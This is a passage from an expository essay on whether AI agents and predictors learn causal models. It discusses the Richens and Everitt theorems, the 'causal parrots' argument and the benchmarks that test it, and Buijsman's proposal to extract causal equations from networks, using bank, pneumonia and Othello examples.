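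A similar procedure for accounts kept out of overdraft gives a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B. Comparing the two results shows that overdrafts affect payments in A but not in B. An agent that assumed the wrong system would lose points. For example, if it waited until q = 0.8 in system A, it would lose 0.4 points per customer at q = 0.6. For larger systems, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the score directly and work back to their causes.

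### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover a predictor fitted to one set of records, like the pneumonia networks, but it is useful as a limit on what such programs can do. If the training data cannot distinguish system A from system B, no training method can guarantee low regret when someone intervenes on overdrafts, however large the network is.

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment she has not seen in use. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical program would need similar knowledge to match her.

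One could object that the conclusion adds little, because doing well under every intervention is so close to knowing the effects of every intervention. Richens and Everitt answer that the decisions depend only on how the score responds, yet reveal causal relations among variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see. The result is substantive, but its assumption is very demanding, since nobody could test a lending program under every intervention on its borrowers' lives. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete models, but they do not prove how much less complete.

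The theorem also leaves open where in a network the causal model lies. It establishes that an observer could reconstruct one from the decisions. Finding the activations that represent it would take internal experiments like those described in earlier sections.

Predictors sometimes learn more than the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the position on the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions unlike those in training. But a bank's records do not determine why people default in the way that the moves in Othello completely determine the position.

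### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goals. A world model here is the set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. One can infer these probabilities from the agent's choices in much the same way as before.

Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. The robot can meet its goal either by turning left and then opening the door at most k times in ten pushes, or by turning right and then opening it more than k times. Turning right is more likely to succeed when k is 6 (65%), and turning left is more likely to succeed when k is 7 (62%). A competent robot therefore switches from right to left at k = 7, which suggests that each push succeeds about 70% of the time.

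Let n be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and let δ be its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0 has to handle 51 subgoals for the error to be at most 0.1, and an agent with δ = 0.5 has to handle 101. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

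In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This kind of world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose a bank knows how likely each combination of overdraft and missed payment is next month if it cuts its interest rate. The bank can plan with those probabilities without knowing whether overdrafts cause missed payments or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

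Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the estimates from agents that choose at random are less precise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over the test goals. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the agent's choices reveal the approximate effects of its actions. They do not reveal counterfactuals, because the probabilities of each action's outcomes do not show how the same case would have turned out under two different actions. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi shows that its memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions.

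### Causal parrots

Nobody has measured a language model's regret under every intervention on an environment, and Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods are enough to produce causal models. But language models often answer causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that they do so by reciting causal knowledge found in their training data.

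A scientist can discover that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from cities and mountains, while a language model can pick up the same fact from an encyclopedia. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out inferring effects from records without causal assumptions. But text often states those assumptions, which Zečević and colleagues call a loophole. They suggest that a model learns correlations among causal statements the way it learns any other pattern in text. Since people also write false things about causes, this would explain why models are right about altitude but wrong about some other causes.

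Zečević and colleagues associate understanding with learning from measurements, and contrast this with merely reading an article. The contrast is too sharp, because most people also learned about altitude and temperature from somebody else. Zečević and colleagues also allow that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. The stronger part of their argument is that the models only recite. If so, the models should fail when no text contains the answer, and researchers can test this with variables that nobody has written about.

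One benchmark in *Think Fast* (2026) describes fictional systems in everyday language. In one problem, the substance Dextranol becomes active when the substance Rexvultane is toxic, unless a nutrient blocks the effect. The model has to find the single change that would bring Dextranol into the desired state, and harder problems have longer chains of causes. Because the substances are invented, a model can't solve the problems by recalling facts about them. But the prompt contains every rule, so success shows that a model can reason from causal rules it is given, not that it can discover them.

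*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models' judgments with people's, and replaces the names of variables with random ten-character strings so that a model can't rely on what it has read about, say, interest rates. The prompts leave out some of the necessary probabilities, so the questions have no single correct answer. The benchmark instead measures whether judgments are consistent and follow sensible patterns, such as judging one cause less likely after learning that another was present.

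Models can also score highly on older benchmarks without causal reasoning, by relying on which words usually go together. *CausalFlip* (2026) therefore includes questions about confounders, chains of causes and common effects. A high score on *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for AI agents that do data science, would count against the parrot argument only if the agents could not have guessed the answers from the variables' names.

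The names and descriptions of variables can greatly affect how well a method draws causal graphs. *DMCD* (2026) describes a method that uses the meanings of variables together with statistical tests. In one test on an industrial process, the researchers removed all the descriptions and left only neutral names such as X₁. They concluded from the result that the method had relied on the descriptions and not on a memorised graph. On other data, where the names were informative, the method still drew good graphs without descriptions. On one dataset its F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that were right with the share of true arrows it found, was 0.79 out of a perfect 1.

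This is evidence against recital in the narrow sense, because the method seems to work out new graphs. It also supports part of what Zečević and colleagues claim, since knowing what variables mean includes knowing what such things usually do, which a language model learns from text. If a bank asked a language model whether overdrafts cause missed payments, the model might give a sensible answer based on what people have written about money. But the records from system A and system B are identical, so they would give the model no basis for answering differently about the two systems.

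Neural networks can learn to infer effects from tables without meaningful variable names, as FADO did, but FADO's causal assumptions came from its simulations. Conclusions are only as good as the assumptions behind them, whether those come from simulations, text or a prompt.

### Extracting causal equations for science

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to predict phenomena they do not fully understand. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman asks whether scientists could extract explanations from these networks, and proposes using causal abstraction to match a small structural causal model to the network. Buijsman cites Wu and colleagues, who did this with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, for the task of judging whether a price lies between two limits. A causal model with at most two intermediate variables captured Alpaca's behaviour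 in 85% of cases.

If the network's inputs and output stand for physical quantities, such as carbon dioxide, sea ice and temperature, scientists can then read the extracted equations as claims about the world. The difficulty is in this last step. Suppose somebody extracts the equation perfectly from the best predictor of missed payments. It is

output = 0.2 + 0.6x,

where x is 1 for an overdrawn customer and 0 otherwise. Read as a causal claim, it is right in system A and wrong in system B.

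Missing confounders distort the equations in the same way. An equation extracted from a network trained on the pneumonia records would show asthma lowering the risk of death. Common effects, also called colliders, distort the equations even when they are among the inputs. In the diabetes example, where blood glucose is the common effect, the equation would show a large breakfast lowering the risk of diabetes. Buijsman acknowledges that adding the missing confounders to the inputs would help, but a predictive model still does not represent how its inputs affect one another. Some networks that predict the climate also violate the conservation of energy, so equations extracted from them would too.

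Even very accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned causes. PkANN, a neural network that predicts how matter is distributed in the universe, differs by less than 1% from the physical simulations its developers trained it on. The philosopher Helen Meskhidze argued that it can help explain why our universe has the distribution it does. Buijsman replies that the physics in the simulations provides the explanation, and that the network only speeds up the calculation.

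Methods designed to learn causal graphs also make mistakes. Buijsman describes one that uses neural networks to compare candidate graphs. In 100 runs on the same data, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also drew one false arrow in 95 of the runs, so getting the same answer repeatedly didn't mean the answer was right. Estimating the size of an effect is more reliable if scientists can supply the graph. In a study of oil spills, researchers did this with double machine learning and found that chemical dispersants slow the breakdown of oil in water with little salt but speed it up in saltier water.

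Richens and Everitt are more optimistic about extraction. They suggest that scientists could always extract a causal model from a program that controls a system well enough under enough changes. But scientists would have to test the program under those changes to find out whether it qualifies, so this approach also needs experiments.

Buijsman therefore treats an extracted equation as a candidate explanation. The equation can suggest which of many possible causes to investigate first, but scientists still have to intervene to test whether it is true. A bank could test the equation for missed payments by giving out top-ups at random. The top-ups would reduce missed payments only in system A.
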